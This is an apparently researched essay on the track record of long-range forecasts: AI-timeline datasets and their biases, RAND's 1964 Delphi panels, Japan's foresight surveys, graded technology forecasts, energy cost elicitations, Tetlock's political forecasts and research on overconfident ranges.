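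People who expect AI soon have more reason to publish, because their views are more surprising and the consequences seem more urgent. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* adds that the way researchers collect dates can strengthen the effect. The original dataset recorded Kurzweil's side of his bet with Kapor as a prediction, but not Kapor's. Later predictions can also go missing before anyone starts collecting. Suppose ten people write books about the world in 2050, and each expects AI in a different decade of the century. Those who expect it before 2050 will write about it and give a date, while the others may never mention it.

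To estimate the size of this bias, AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people.

| Survey | Median date in the survey | Median date in comparable public statements |
|---|---|---|
| Kruel interviews, AI researchers | 2062 | 2051 |
| Kruel interviews, AGI researchers | 2031 | 2033 |
| AGI-09 conference | 2040 | 2033 |
| Bainbridge, technology experts | 2085 | 2062 |

In three more surveys, the median fell within the range spanned by comparable groups. AI Impacts concluded that the dates in public statements are too early by less than a decade. The error could be larger, because people often state a year by which they are fairly sure AI will have arrived, which is later than the year by which they think it is 50% likely.

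Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the predictions in AI Impacts' collection came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and people the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. People in the same group tend to share assumptions. For example, Muehlhauser thinks Moravec's and Kurzweil's hardware estimates may have strongly influenced many later forecasts.

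Suppose 45 of the 65 predictions come from three groups of 15, and the correlation within each group is 0.5. Under the formula for grouped observations, those 45 carry about as much information about informed opinion as six independent predictions, and all 65 carry about as much as 26.

Newer collections have similar problems. *Timelines to Transformative AI* says that starting from a list of well-known people may have favoured those who expected AI soon. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* raises the same doubt about Metaculus, where most AGI forecasts seem to come from people unusually interested in AI.

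### What the disagreement proves

Wide disagreement is the finding from 2012 that has held up best. It also puts a minimum on the forecasters' errors, whenever AGI arrives. For any set of dates,

(typical error)² = (spread of the dates)² + (distance from their average to the true date)²

where the typical error is the root mean square and the spread is the standard deviation. Leaving out dates after 2100, Armstrong and colleagues put the spread at 26 years. The typical error of those dates must therefore be at least 26 years, even if their average turns out to be exactly right. If the average is ten years out, the typical error is about 28 years. The 26 comes from the unedited dataset, but AI Impacts also found that predictions differed by a century or so.

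These findings don't show that the group as a whole was wrong, since early and late dates may cancel out in the average. They also don't show that the forecasters were too certain of their dates. Muehlhauser's 70% range, for example, ran from about 2025 to 2135, which includes the median date of every group that AI Impacts compared.

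## How well did expert panels that published quartiles do?

In 1964, RAND published ranges of years for more than a hundred future developments, and many of those ranges have since ended. This makes it possible to check whether the forecasters' ranges were too narrow, which can't be done with the collections of AI dates.

RAND used the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire separately and anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers, and then answer again. This keeps the loudest or most senior person in a meeting from deciding the group's opinion. Gordon and Helmer (1964) approached about 150 people for *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, and 82 answered. Of those who answered, 35 worked at RAND and seven more were its consultants. The others included Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke, but only five of the 82 were writers by profession, while 51 were engineers,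 physical scientists, mathematicians or logicians.

The six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, war prevention and weapons. Each panel received four questionnaires about two months apart, and an average of 14 or 15 people returned each one.

### What the bars show

In the first round, the panel on scientific breakthroughs listed inventions that its members thought the world needed and could have within 50 years. In the second, the members received 49 of these suggestions and divided the probability of each among periods from the next few years to "after 2013 or never". Gordon and Helmer used each answer to work out the year by which that expert gave the event a 50% chance. In later questionnaires, the experts gave this year directly, and three of the panels also gave the year by which they were 90% confident it would have happened. Experts whose answers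 were far from the majority's had to explain why, and the others received their reasons with the next questionnaire.

Each bar in the published charts covers the middle half of the years by which the experts gave an event a 50% chance of having happened, and peaks at the median. The bar for fusion power runs from 1980 to 2000 and peaks at 1986. A quarter of the experts therefore chose a year before 1980, and another quarter chose one after 2000. The bars show how much the experts disagreed, so they aren't credible intervals. The second-round answers would have been much more useful for scoring, because each expert had spread probability over the whole future, but Gordon and Helmer published only the medians and quartiles.

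They also measured how the spread grew with distance. On average, the quartile range was as wide as the median date was far away, and the median lay about a third of the way along it. If the median was x years ahead, the range ran from about

(2/3)x to (5/3)x

years ahead. For an event with a median of 2000, which was 36 years away, that gives 1988 to 2024. The far end is 2.5 times as distant as the near end, almost the same proportion as in I. J. Good's ranges of 1959 and 1970.

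### Eleven ranges scored

Robert Ament reviewed the 1964 forecasts in 1970, when very few of the ranges had closed. Scoring them is easier now that more have closed. Most of the ranges appear only as bars on a chart, but Gordon and Helmer also gave some as numbers. The table covers eleven of these. It leaves out ranges that are still open or end in "never", and a few events that are hard to date because they are vague or military. Events that have not happened could arrive in 2027 at the earliest.

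| Event | Median | Quartile range | Arrival, and the reason for the date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide satellite communications | 1968 | 1967–1970 | 1969: Intelsat had satellites over all three major oceans | inside |
| Effective birth control by the pill or other cheap means | 1970 | 1970–1983 | about 1965: the pill had become a leading contraceptive in the United States | 5 years too soon for the range |
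| New ultra-light synthetic materials | 1971 | 1970–1978 | 1971: the Japanese company Toray began commercial production of carbon fibre | inside |
| Reliable weather forecasts | 1975 | 1972–1988 | about 1980: Europe's joint forecasting centre had begun regular forecasts for several days ahead | inside |
| Widely accepted drugs that change personality | 1983 | 1980–2000 | about 1990: Prozac had come into wide use | inside, but disputable |
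| Fusion power | 1986 | 1980–2000 | not yet: no fusion plant supplies electricity | at least 27 years late |
| Regional weather control at acceptable cost | 1990 | 1987–2000 | not yet: cloud seeding has only modest effects | at least 27 years late |
| Machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | 1984–2000 | 2023: ChatGPT scored 155 on verbal questions | 23 years late |
| Rocket fuel and raw materials made on the Moon | 1990 | 1980–2020 | not yet: nobody has built a plant there | at least 7 years late |
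| General immunization against bacteria and viruses | 1994 | 1983–2000 | not yet: each vaccine still protects against particular diseases | at least 27 years late |
| Correction of some hereditary defects by changing genes | 2000 | 1990–2010 | 2000: French doctors reported that gene therapy had given working immune systems to babies born without them | inside |

Five of the eleven events (45%) happened within their predicted ranges. One happened five years before its range began, and the other five happened late or have not happened at all. The panels did well with the near future. Three of the four events with medians before 1980 happened within their ranges, and the exception was the pill. Only two of the seven events with later medians did, and four of the other five missed their ranges by 23 years or more.

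Some of these verdicts are debatable. The weather forecasts are a hit if "reliable" means two or three days ahead, but requiring the same reliability at five days would give a later date and probably a miss. Prozac treats depression, and the panel may have meant drugs that healthy people take to become more outgoing. A strict grader who rejected both would count three hits in eleven.

Coverage of 45% would be about right for 50% credible intervals, but for quartile ranges the closeness to 50% is mostly luck. Even the imbalance between early and late misses is weak evidence, because if each event had a 25% chance of coming after its range, five or more late misses out of eleven would happen about one time in nine.

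The 90% dates give a better test because the experts stated that confidence level themselves. Gordon and Helmer found that a 90% date was typically 1.8 times as far away as the 50% date, and usually between 1.6 and 2.0 times. The median for fusion was 22 years ahead, so at the typical ratio an expert was 90% sure of having it within about 40 years, or by 2004. Even with a ratio of 2.0, all five events missed their 90% dates, which would be 2008 for fusion, 2016 for weather control, the IQ machine and the lunar factory, and 2024 for general immunization.

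If the events were independent, calibrated forecasters would miss five or more of eleven such deadlines about one time in 360. This points to overconfidence about the more distant events, but it is not conclusive, because the deadlines come from an average ratio instead of each event's own 90% date, and the eleven events are not a random sample. Fusion and the lunar factory also both depended on government spending.

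Looking back in *The Delphi Method*, Gordon (2016) judged the study more favorably, naming thirteen forecasts that were on target and five big misses. He counts automatic translation, X-ray lasers and artificial organs among the successes, and fusion, immunization, weather control and a landing on Mars among the misses. He seems to have asked mainly whether each thing had happened, which is a much easier test than whether it happened within the predicted years.

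The fifth miss on his list was in the other direction. The population panel expected 5.1 billion people in 2000 and 8 billion by 2100. The actual figure for 2000 was about 6.1 billion, and Bauman (2020) notes in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* that the population had already reached 7.8 billion, so the panel's later date was about 80 years too late. The panel had deliberately forecast slower growth than past trends implied because its members expected birth control to spread.

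### Did agreement bring accuracy?

Gordon and Helmer asked the automation panel about an intelligent machine in three rounds, and changed the question between rounds. They first asked when computers would become the most significant intelligence on earth, and at least a quarter of the panel answered "never". In the next round, they asked about a machine that comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150. The range was 1985 to 2025, with a median of 1995. In the last round, they explained that "comprehends" meant only that the machine could respond to questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams. The median moved to 1990 and the range to 1984–2000.

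In 2003, three years after that range ended, a program that Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe wrote specifically for IQ tests scored only about average. Twenty years later, the psychologist Eka Roivainen gave ChatGPT most of the verbal part of a standard adult IQ test, and it scored 155. Someone who also requires diagrams would pick a later year, perhaps 2025 or 2026, because language models could handle text long before they could reliably interpret pictures.

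If the date is 2023, the panel's earlier range contained it, but the final range ended 23 years too early, in 2000. Between those two rounds, the early end of the range moved by one year and the late end moved 25 years earlier. The panel reached agreement almost entirely by dropping its later dates, including the correct one. The clearer wording may have persuaded some members that the task was easier than they had thought, but 2000 was still too early.

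Throughout the study, when Gordon and Helmer repeated a question, the final quartile range was typically five eighths as wide as the first. The automation panel's ranges shrank least, to 73% of their original width, and the science panel's shrank most, to 60%.

This would be an improvement if the experts had learned something from each other's reasons. But there are other explanations. Gordon and Helmer had reworded many of the questions, and they acknowledged that showing people the majority view puts mild social pressure on them. The panels' membership also kept changing. In each panel, 36% to 53% of the members answered only one of the four questionnaires, so some of the dissenters may have left.

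If experts narrow a range without learning anything new, it becomes less likely to contain the true date. Suppose a range has a 50% chance of containing the date and the errors follow a bell curve. Shrinking the range to five eighths of its width around the same centre lowers that chance to about a third.

Gordon and Helmer gave figures for every round in two other cases, and in both, agreement seems to have made the forecast more accurate. The range for correcting hereditary defects narrowed from 1982–2033 to 1990–2010, while the median moved from 1993 to 2000, the year the table gives for that event. For personality drugs, the median fell from 2050 to 1983, much closer to the actual date of 1990 if Prozac counts as one. Three cases, one of them disputable, are too few to show whether agreement usually made the panels more accurate.

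Repetition doesn't always make forecasts more optimistic. Yokoo and Koshiba, in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, studied a Japanese survey in which experts also answered the same questions twice. Their dates were closer together in the second round, but about a fifth of the forecasts were two or three years later than in the first.

### Japan's fifty-year series

That survey is part of the longest series of its kind, a national Delphi survey that Japan has run about every five years since 1971. Each survey looks roughly thirty years ahead. The first five each had between 1,316 and 2,482 respondents, many more than RAND's panels. *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) reports that groups of experts reviewed those five surveys in 2009 and judged that about 70% of the topics had come true at least in part.

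Most of that figure comes from topics that were realized only in part. The Institute for Future Engineering's *科学技術予測調査の実現率に関する調査* (2011), a study of these realization rates, reports them as they stood about twenty years after each survey. The numbers of topics come from Yokoo.

| Survey | Topics | Year of check | Fully realized | Partly realized | Not realized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 644 | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
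| 1977 | 656 | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 800 | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1987 | 1,071 | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 1992 | 1,149 | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The share of full successes fell with every survey, but the later surveys also had harder questions, so the experts were not necessarily getting worse. Topics that respondents expected fairly soon made up 24% of the first survey and less than 2% of the fifth. The institute adds that more of the later questions were about when a technology would be in widespread use. Widespread use depends on society as well as engineering and is hard to judge, so the graders often chose "partly realized".

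These percentages don't measure whether the predicted dates were right. The assessors chose not to compare predicted and actual years, because they often could not tell exactly when a topic had come true. A technology predicted for 1985 that arrived in 2005 counts as a success in the 2009 check, although a 20-year delay would make RAND's fusion forecast a clear miss. The checks after twenty years also count as unrealized some topics whose predicted dates had not yet passed.

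Yokoo does give some evidence about timing, and the results differ greatly by field. The assessors found that 20% to 30% of the topics not yet due after twenty years had already come true at least in part, many of them in biology and medicine. The 1992 survey had 46 life science topics with predicted dates after 2010, and the assessors judged 29 of them fully or partly realized by the end of 2009. In energy and in space, only one or two topics had come true early.

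Thirteen topics from the 1992 survey came more than five years early by this measure, but the assessors marked all thirteen as only partly realized. Some of these marks look generous. The thirteen include AI that imitates the brain's thought processes, which the respondents had expected in 2017, and artificial rain for use in droughts. A grader this lenient about artificial rain might also give RAND's panel partial credit for weather control.

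Cloning is a clearer case of experts being too cautious. In the sixth survey, they predicted that livestock would be cloned from body cells in 2015. They had answered just before February 1997, when scientists in Scotland announced Dolly the sheep. Yokoo blames the use of medians, which don't show the answers of the few people who foresee a breakthrough.

For other topics, the forecast dates kept moving later. In 1977 the respondents expected that by 1993 there would be a way to prevent cancer from spreading through the body. The next three surveys each gave two dates, because the topic appeared under both medicine and life science: 1999 and 2003, then 2002 and 2005, then 2007 and 2011. All of these dates were 15 to 21 years away when the experts gave them. The ninth survey forecast that a drug to prevent this spread would be developed in 2023.

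Some failures are poor evidence of how well the experts judged timing. About 30% of the unrealized topics in the fourth and fifth surveys had failed because a different technology had taken over. For example, the 1992 respondents expected a worldwide network of digital telephone lines called ISDN by 2004, but other ways of connecting people made it unnecessary. A scorer has to record a miss, even though the people who wanted ISDN for sending data got what they needed by other means.

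### The dispute over Delphi

RAND itself published the best-known attack on Delphi, Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974). Sackman judged the method by the usual standards for experiments, questionnaires and sampling. He concluded that it was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated in principle, and probably in practice too. He wanted researchers to replace it with properly tested questionnaires, except perhaps in informal exercises meant to stimulate ideas.

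A follow-up study supported him three years later. Kreling (1977), in *Should we trust the oracle?*, asked the contributors to a 1969 Delphi forecast to review their predictions. The forecasts had been too optimistic, and many of the contributors had become thoroughly disillusioned with the project. Eight years is a short time to judge long-range forecasts, but it is long enough to show which dates were much too early.

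Before Sackman wrote, Gordon and Helmer had already admitted that perhaps a majority of their questions were ambiguous, that people had answered outside their expertise, and that they had not pressed hard enough for the reasons behind minority opinions. They did not claim that the predictions were reliable. They argued that planners have to rely on somebody's intuition about the distant future, and that most of the objections apply even more strongly to less systematic ways of collecting intuitions.

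That is a reasonable defence, but it depends on a comparison they did not make. To show that Delphi is better than the alternatives, someone would have to put the same questions to a Delphi panel, an ordinary committee and experts who answer only once, and then wait for the outcomes. The 1964 study and the Japanese assessments have no such comparison groups.

Gordon makes a larger concession in his later defence of Delphi. He writes that a panel's results don't predict what a larger population, or even another Delphi panel, would answer. He values the method for the ideas it produces, including the arguments for extreme positions. This answers Sackman's complaint about sampling, but it also means that a published quartile range describes only one group's opinions, and another panel might have given fusion a different range.

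The 1964 study offers a small test of how much panels differ, because its science and automation panels both forecast a direct link between the human brain and a computer that would extend a person's intelligence. The science panel's median was 2020, with a range from 1990 to never, and the automation panel's was 2010, with a range from 1985 to 2600. The ten-year gap between the medians is small for an event about half a century away. However, the panels were not fully independent, since many respondents worked at RAND and everyone received copies of all six panels' questionnaires.

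## How have forecasts of other technologies scored?

Eleven RAND ranges are too few to show how technology forecasts usually turn out. Researchers have graded several larger collections, but most of the forecasts in them named a single year and gave no probability. The researchers therefore usually report a hit rate, the share of forecasts that came true.

The most famous collection of forecasts is in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation. They listed a hundred innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reports how eight reviewers graded the list. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) grades forecasts from many documents for the US Defense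 Department. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) applies much the same method to forecasts at least ten years ahead, including some about population and the economy. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) grades forecasts from the 1990s about the weapons and equipment of 2020.

| Grading | Forecasts | What counted as a hit | Hit rate |
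|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations for 2000 | achieved by 2000, on the average of eight grades | about 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | up to 10 years ahead | arrival within 30% of the predicted wait | 38–39% |
| same | 11 or more years ahead | same | 14% |
| Mullins | 435, all subjects, 10 or more years ahead | same, or inside the range if the forecaster gave one | 35% |
| same | the 128 about technology | same | 37% |
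| Kott and Perconti | 81 about military technology in 2020 | ready for use by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |

### Deadlines and windows

The rates run from 14% to 76% largely because the graders used different rules. Under the 30% rule, a forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 is a hit only if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. Kott and Perconti set only a deadline, so they count a weapon that was ready in 2001 the same as one that was ready in 2019. They describe their 76% as far higher than the 14% that Fye and colleagues found, but the same set of predictions could easily get both scores, depending on the rule.

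Kott and Perconti were generous in other ways. They took their 81 statements from five sources, one of them a novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists graded the statements by 2018, two years before the deadline. A technology counted as ready if someone, in any country, had built a complete system that had passed qualification tests, had put the technology on sale, or was using it experimentally.

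Some of the statements contradict each other. The list includes a forecast that an aircraft would carry a laser able to destroy other aircraft, and another that no ground or air platform would have laser weapons. It has a similar pair about electromagnetic guns. Whatever happened, one forecast in each pair would be roughly right. The category containing these pairs averaged 0.50, the lowest of the seven.

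Grading before the deadline leaves even more room for optimism. In *How Accurate Are Your Forecasts?*, Hines reviewed forecasts for 2025 that he had helped to write in the 1990s. One was that energy use per person in rich countries would fall to 66% of its 1990 level. Hines wrote in 2009 that this would not happen if present trends continued, but he marked it "on track" because attitudes to energy seemed to be changing.

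Albright's result holds up better. His reviewers used a five-point scale, and an innovation counted as achieved if its average grade was at least "a good prediction of innovation that has materialized". They agreed most about plainly worded items, such as satellite broadcasts to home receivers, and least about vague ones, such as new techniques for keeping fit. Andy Hines later judged the same hundred innovations, trying to be strict, and found that 49% had clearly happened by 2000 and another 25% had come close.

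### Computers were easier to forecast

In three of these studies, forecasts about computing did better than the rest. About 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts on computers and communication came true, compared with under half in every other field. Pervasive business use of computers was among their best-rated forecasts, while human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining were among the worst. Kott and Perconti found an average accuracy of 0.87 for forecasts of military technologies that collect or process information and 0.65 for those with physical effects. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but they could not explain why from their data.

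Albright's explanation is that computing power was already rising steadily in 1967 and its cost was falling, so forecasters could extend those trends. That fits the success of Moravec's hardware predictions, but when human-level AI arrives also depends on someone finding the right software.

### Errors grow with the wait

The two studies that used the 30% rule had different results on whether forecasts get less accurate as they look further ahead. Fye and colleagues found that the hit rate fell from 38–39% for forecasts up to ten years ahead to 14% for longer ones. Mullins found hit rates of 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that. The forecasts Mullins scored covered different subjects from those in the Fye study, and about a third concerned population, which changes slowly.

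The rule allows longer forecasts a wider margin of error. A ten-year forecast can be wrong by three years and still count as a hit, while a thirty-year forecast can be wrong by nine. A flat hit rate therefore means that typical errors grow in proportion to the length of the forecast, not that distant dates are as easy to predict as near ones. Disagreement among RAND's experts also grew in proportion to the length of the forecast.

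The rule in effect puts a range around every single-year forecast, so the hit rate shows roughly how wide a realistic range would have to be. Suppose the errors, measured as ratios, follow a bell curve, and forecasts are neither too early nor too late on average. If a window of 30% either way contains 37% of the dates, as it did for Mullins's technology forecasts, an 80% range has to run from the predicted wait divided by 2.3 to the predicted wait multiplied by 2.3, whereas Good divided and multiplied by only 1½. A forecast of 20 years would need a range of about 9 to 46 years.

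Forecasts may well be too early on average, even though Fye and colleagues and Mullins both concluded that events were as likely to come before the predicted date as after it. Mullins could measure the error in a predicted date only for events that had a date of arrival, so the statistical analysis covered 236 of the 423 forecasts and excluded anything that had still not happened. Mullins also removed twelve outliers, all of which had arrived more than 23 years late. Both exclusions make forecasters look less optimistic than they were.

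### Do some methods work better?

Fye and colleagues tested nine features of a forecast and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Forecasts based on numerical trends did best. In 2012, Mullins extended that project to 1,055 verified forecasts from 300 documents. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) reports that six of the eight methods beat a random guess in the larger sample. Experts were more accurate than trend-based forecasts about whether something would happen, but less accurate about when.

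In the 2018 study, quantitative trends also did better on timing, scoring 49% after outliers were removed, compared with 17% for expert opinion. But nearly all the expert forecasts came from RAND's 1964 report, and many of the trend forecasts were United Nations projections of city populations. Population is easier to project than a new invention, so the difference in subject, rather than method, may explain much of the gap.

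Mullins also claims that every method did better than guessing, which Mullins estimates would score 21%. The test doesn't support this claim, because it could show only that a method was worse than guessing, and Mullins counted every method not shown to be worse as better. Expert opinion scored 17% but still counted as better, because a shortfall that small could be bad luck.

Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared American predictions with what followed and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. General technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and specific expertise was unrelated to it.

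### Why a hit rate says little about calibration

Whether a 45% hit rate is good depends on how confident the forecasters were, and most of these collections don't show that. Kott and Perconti made the problem worse by removing the hedges from statements before grading them. If a source said that a technology might be available by 2020 given enough research progress, they graded the claim that it would be available by 2020.

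Kahn and Wiener are a partial exception, because they left some clues about their confidence. They wrote that for each of their hundred innovations one could find a responsible opinion that it was very likely before 2000, and that they "would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates". Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, considers two readings. Kahn and Wiener may have expected 90 to 95 of the innovations to happen, or they may have agreed that 90 to 95 of them each had a "great likelihood" of happening, which could mean a chance anywhere from 65% to 90%.

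Muehlhauser prefers the first reading because Kahn and Wiener next listed 25 "less likely" possibilities, which they called even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. The top of that range is odds of five to one in favour, or a probability of 83%. If everything on the first list was more likely than the possibilities on the second, each item on it must have had a chance above 83%.

About 45 of Kahn and Wiener's hundred forecasts came true, so they were overconfident on either reading if the forecasts were independent. The forecasts weren't fully independent, though, since the computing ones tended to succeed together and many of the others failed. Suppose the hundred carried only as much information as ten independent forecasts, five of which came true. Forecasters who gave each one an 83% chance would do that badly about one time in 65, while those who gave each one 65% would do so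 about one time in four. The case for overconfidence is therefore strong on the 83% reading, which Muehlhauser prefers, and weaker on the 65% reading. Grades for the 25 less likely items would show whether Kahn and Wiener could at least tell the likelier innovations from the rest.

In a 2019 review for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser listed seven obstacles to learning from old long-range forecasts. Vague wording and unstated confidence have caused the most trouble so far. Even a precise forecast may be impossible to check. A 1967 forecast predicted the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the two sources that Mullins's team found disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

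Graders also rarely know how hard a forecast was. Someone who gives a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast isn't informative. Graders could compare a forecast with a poll from the same period or a simple extrapolation, but few old studies have either. Muehlhauser adds that the forecasters had little incentive to be accurate, since hardly anyone planned to check their work, and that the studies were not designed to show why some forecasts did better. Finally, he cautions that a forecasting exercise from the 1960s may be a poor guide to forecasts made today by people with different training and different questions.

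Muehlhauser was especially wary of Mullins's study, although he had commissioned it. The study treats every forecast as a claim that something would first happen in about a given year, which leads to odd results. For instance, RAND's panel expected soldiers to have light rocket weapons by 1984, but the bazooka dates from 1942. Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from the study, and the 80% range calculated above from its hit rate deserves the same caution.

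### Energy costs

Studies of energy technology avoid some of these problems because the experts gave probabilities and the outcome was a price. In an expert elicitation, researchers ask specialists for a range of future costs and how sure they are of it. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared such forecasts for six energy technologies with actual costs in 2019.

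Meng and colleagues ran simple trend models on the same technologies, starting from various years in the past. Some models used Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. If the percentage is 20% and total production grows eightfold, which is three doublings, the cost falls to 0.8³, or about half. The other models used Moore's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year.

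The models' ranges contained the 2019 costs more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' central forecasts were closer to those costs. The experts' ranges for 2030 also tended to be narrower than the models'. For almost all the technologies, costs had fallen further by 2019 than either group had forecast.

These forecasts implied dates that were too late, because someone who expects costs to fall more slowly than they do will also give too late a year for solar power to become cheaper than coal. The AI pioneers and RAND's panels mostly gave dates that were too early. Since narrow ranges can miss on either side, simply moving a new range later would be the wrong correction.

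Experts do respond to such errors, at least afterwards. Wiser and colleagues (2021), in *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*, surveyed wind specialists again after five years in which costs had dropped. The new cost forecasts were low enough that wind might supply more of the world's energy than people had expected. Wiser and colleagues compared the two surveys and concluded that future costs were still very uncertain, and that the results showed both the value and the limits of using experts to reveal that uncertainty.

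The trend models' success is hard to repeat for a technology that does not exist yet, because the models need a record of past costs. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a press release from an Italian climate research centre, notes that expert opinion is often the only information about emerging technologies, because nobody has collected the data. Someone forecasting AGI can extend trends in computing power or test scores, but must still judge what level would be enough.

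### Political forecasts up to 25 years ahead

The best long-range test of forecasts with stated probabilities is about world politics. In 1988 and 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists and other well-educated forecasters how likely certain changes were within 5, 10 and 25 years. The last of the 25-year questions could be settled in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues then scored the answers in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023).

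One set of questions was about which countries would openly become nuclear powers, and the other was about which borders would change through secession, war or negotiation. The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better. The last column is for an imaginary forecaster who gives every country the same probability, equal to the share of cases in which the change happened. Nobody could have known that share in advance, so this is a demanding standard.

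| Question | How often it happened | Specialists | Others | Same probability for every country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear power, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| New nuclear power, 10 years | 10% | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| New nuclear power, 25 years | 12% | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Border change, 5 years | 10% | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Border change, 10 years | 13% | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
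| Border change, 25 years | 23% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The forecasters were less accurate over longer periods, but they still had some foresight 25 years ahead. Nuclear specialists gave an average probability of 72% to countries that became nuclear powers within 25 years and 9% to those that did not. The other forecasters gave 52% and 13%. Specialist knowledge made no difference to the accuracy of forecasts about borders.

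The forecasters were also well calibrated. Across all periods, the typical gap between the probability they gave and how often such events happened was about five percentage points. This is much better than Kahn and Wiener's record, and it is evidence that people can attach sensible probabilities to events decades away.

But the test was fairly easy. Tetlock and colleagues had deliberately chosen things that change slowly, and 65% of all answers were zero, which is usually right when most countries never change. Forecasters did less well when they gave a probability above 50%. Among nuclear forecasts above 50%, 77% of the specialists' came true, compared with 55% of the others'.

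The evidence also rests on very few events, since only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers in the period. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they worked through roughly one country a minute. Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if Iran had built a bomb, to check whether luck explained the specialists' lead. The specialists still led, but a nuclear war would have hurt their scores more than the others', because the specialists had thought such a war less likely.

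The forecasters had some trouble with how risk adds up. If the chance of an event in each five-year period is f, the chance that it happens at least once in T periods is

1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

so a 20% chance in five years becomes 36% in ten and 67% in twenty-five. Most people who gave at least 10% for the first five years gave less than this formula implies for the later dates. In a forecast of when a technology will arrive, the same habit would leave too much probability on dates beyond the forecaster's horizon. The formula assumes that the risk stays constant, though, which is a poor assumption for a technology on which people are making progress.

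### Why people give narrow ranges

The psychological experiments test only how well people set ranges, because they ask about facts already recorded in an almanac. A range misses the true answer only because the person misjudged how much they knew. In Alpert and Raiffa's experiment, students gave ranges they were 98% sure contained the true answer, but the ranges contained it only 58% of the time.

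People seem to be more overconfident when they give ranges than when they make simple statements. Muehlhauser cites a widely used 1982 review by Lichtenstein and colleagues of studies in which people answered general knowledge questions of medium or high difficulty. When they said they were 90% sure of an answer, they were right 70% to 80% of the time. Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman found in *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates* (2004) that people who chose between two possible answers were much less overconfident than people who gave ranges. The ranges were sometimes only 40% as wide as they should have been.

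The wording of the request matters too. Soll and Klayman found that people did better when they were asked for the low end and the high end in separate questions than when they were asked for a single range. One likely reason is that each question makes people think again about why the answer could be that low or that high.

In *When 90% Confidence Intervals Are 50% Certain* (2005), Karl Halvor Teigen and Magne Jørgensen asked people for 90% ranges and then asked how likely those ranges were to be right. Some groups put the chance at 50% or less, and the actual hit rates were even lower. The width of the ranges also hardly changed when the experimenters asked for a different level of confidence. People seem to choose a range that feels reasonable and mostly ignore the percentage. Similarly, when Yaniv and Foster's students were asked for 95% ranges, they gave ranges no wider than those for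 casual conversation.

If so, a stated "90%" on an old forecast may be less informative than it seems, and treating an unlabelled range as a 50% range may be closer to what its author believed. Teigen and Jørgensen could get wider ranges by asking people which values were improbable instead of which were likely. Vinge similarly named the years that would surprise him, which is a small reason to expect his range to be less overprecise than one from a forecaster who named the likely years.

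Forecasters who want an audience have another reason to give narrow ranges, because most of the people Yaniv and Foster asked preferred a narrow, wrong estimate to a correct one that was too wide to be useful. "Between 2030 and 2040" makes a better headline than "between 2028 and 2100", even if the second is the range the forecaster actually believes has an 80% chance of being right.

### Claimed and actual coverage

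The table puts the measured results together. For Tetlock's forecasters, it compares the average probability they gave with how often the event happened.

| Who forecast what | Form of forecast | Claimed | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND panels, 1964: new technologies | date by which it would have happened | 90% | 55% (6 of 11) |
| Kahn and Wiener, 1967: innovations by 2000 | fixed deadline | over 83%, on Muehlhauser's reading | about 45% |
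| Tetlock and colleagues: new nuclear powers within 25 years | probability | 17% | 12% |
| same: border changes within 25 years | probability | 20% | 23% |
| Alpert and Raiffa: uncertain quantities | range | 98% | 58% |
| Yaniv and Foster: almanac facts | range | 95% | 43% |
| Lichtenstein and colleagues' review: general knowledge | single answer | 90% | 70–80% |

The first two rows are most like forecasts of when a technology will arrive, because they are about inventions that did not exist and might never. In both, about half of the things that forecasters considered nearly certain happened in time. The almanac experiments give similar figures, but the students had little time and no special knowledge. Tetlock's forecasters did far better, but their questions were about familiar kinds of events whose frequency can be roughly estimated from history.

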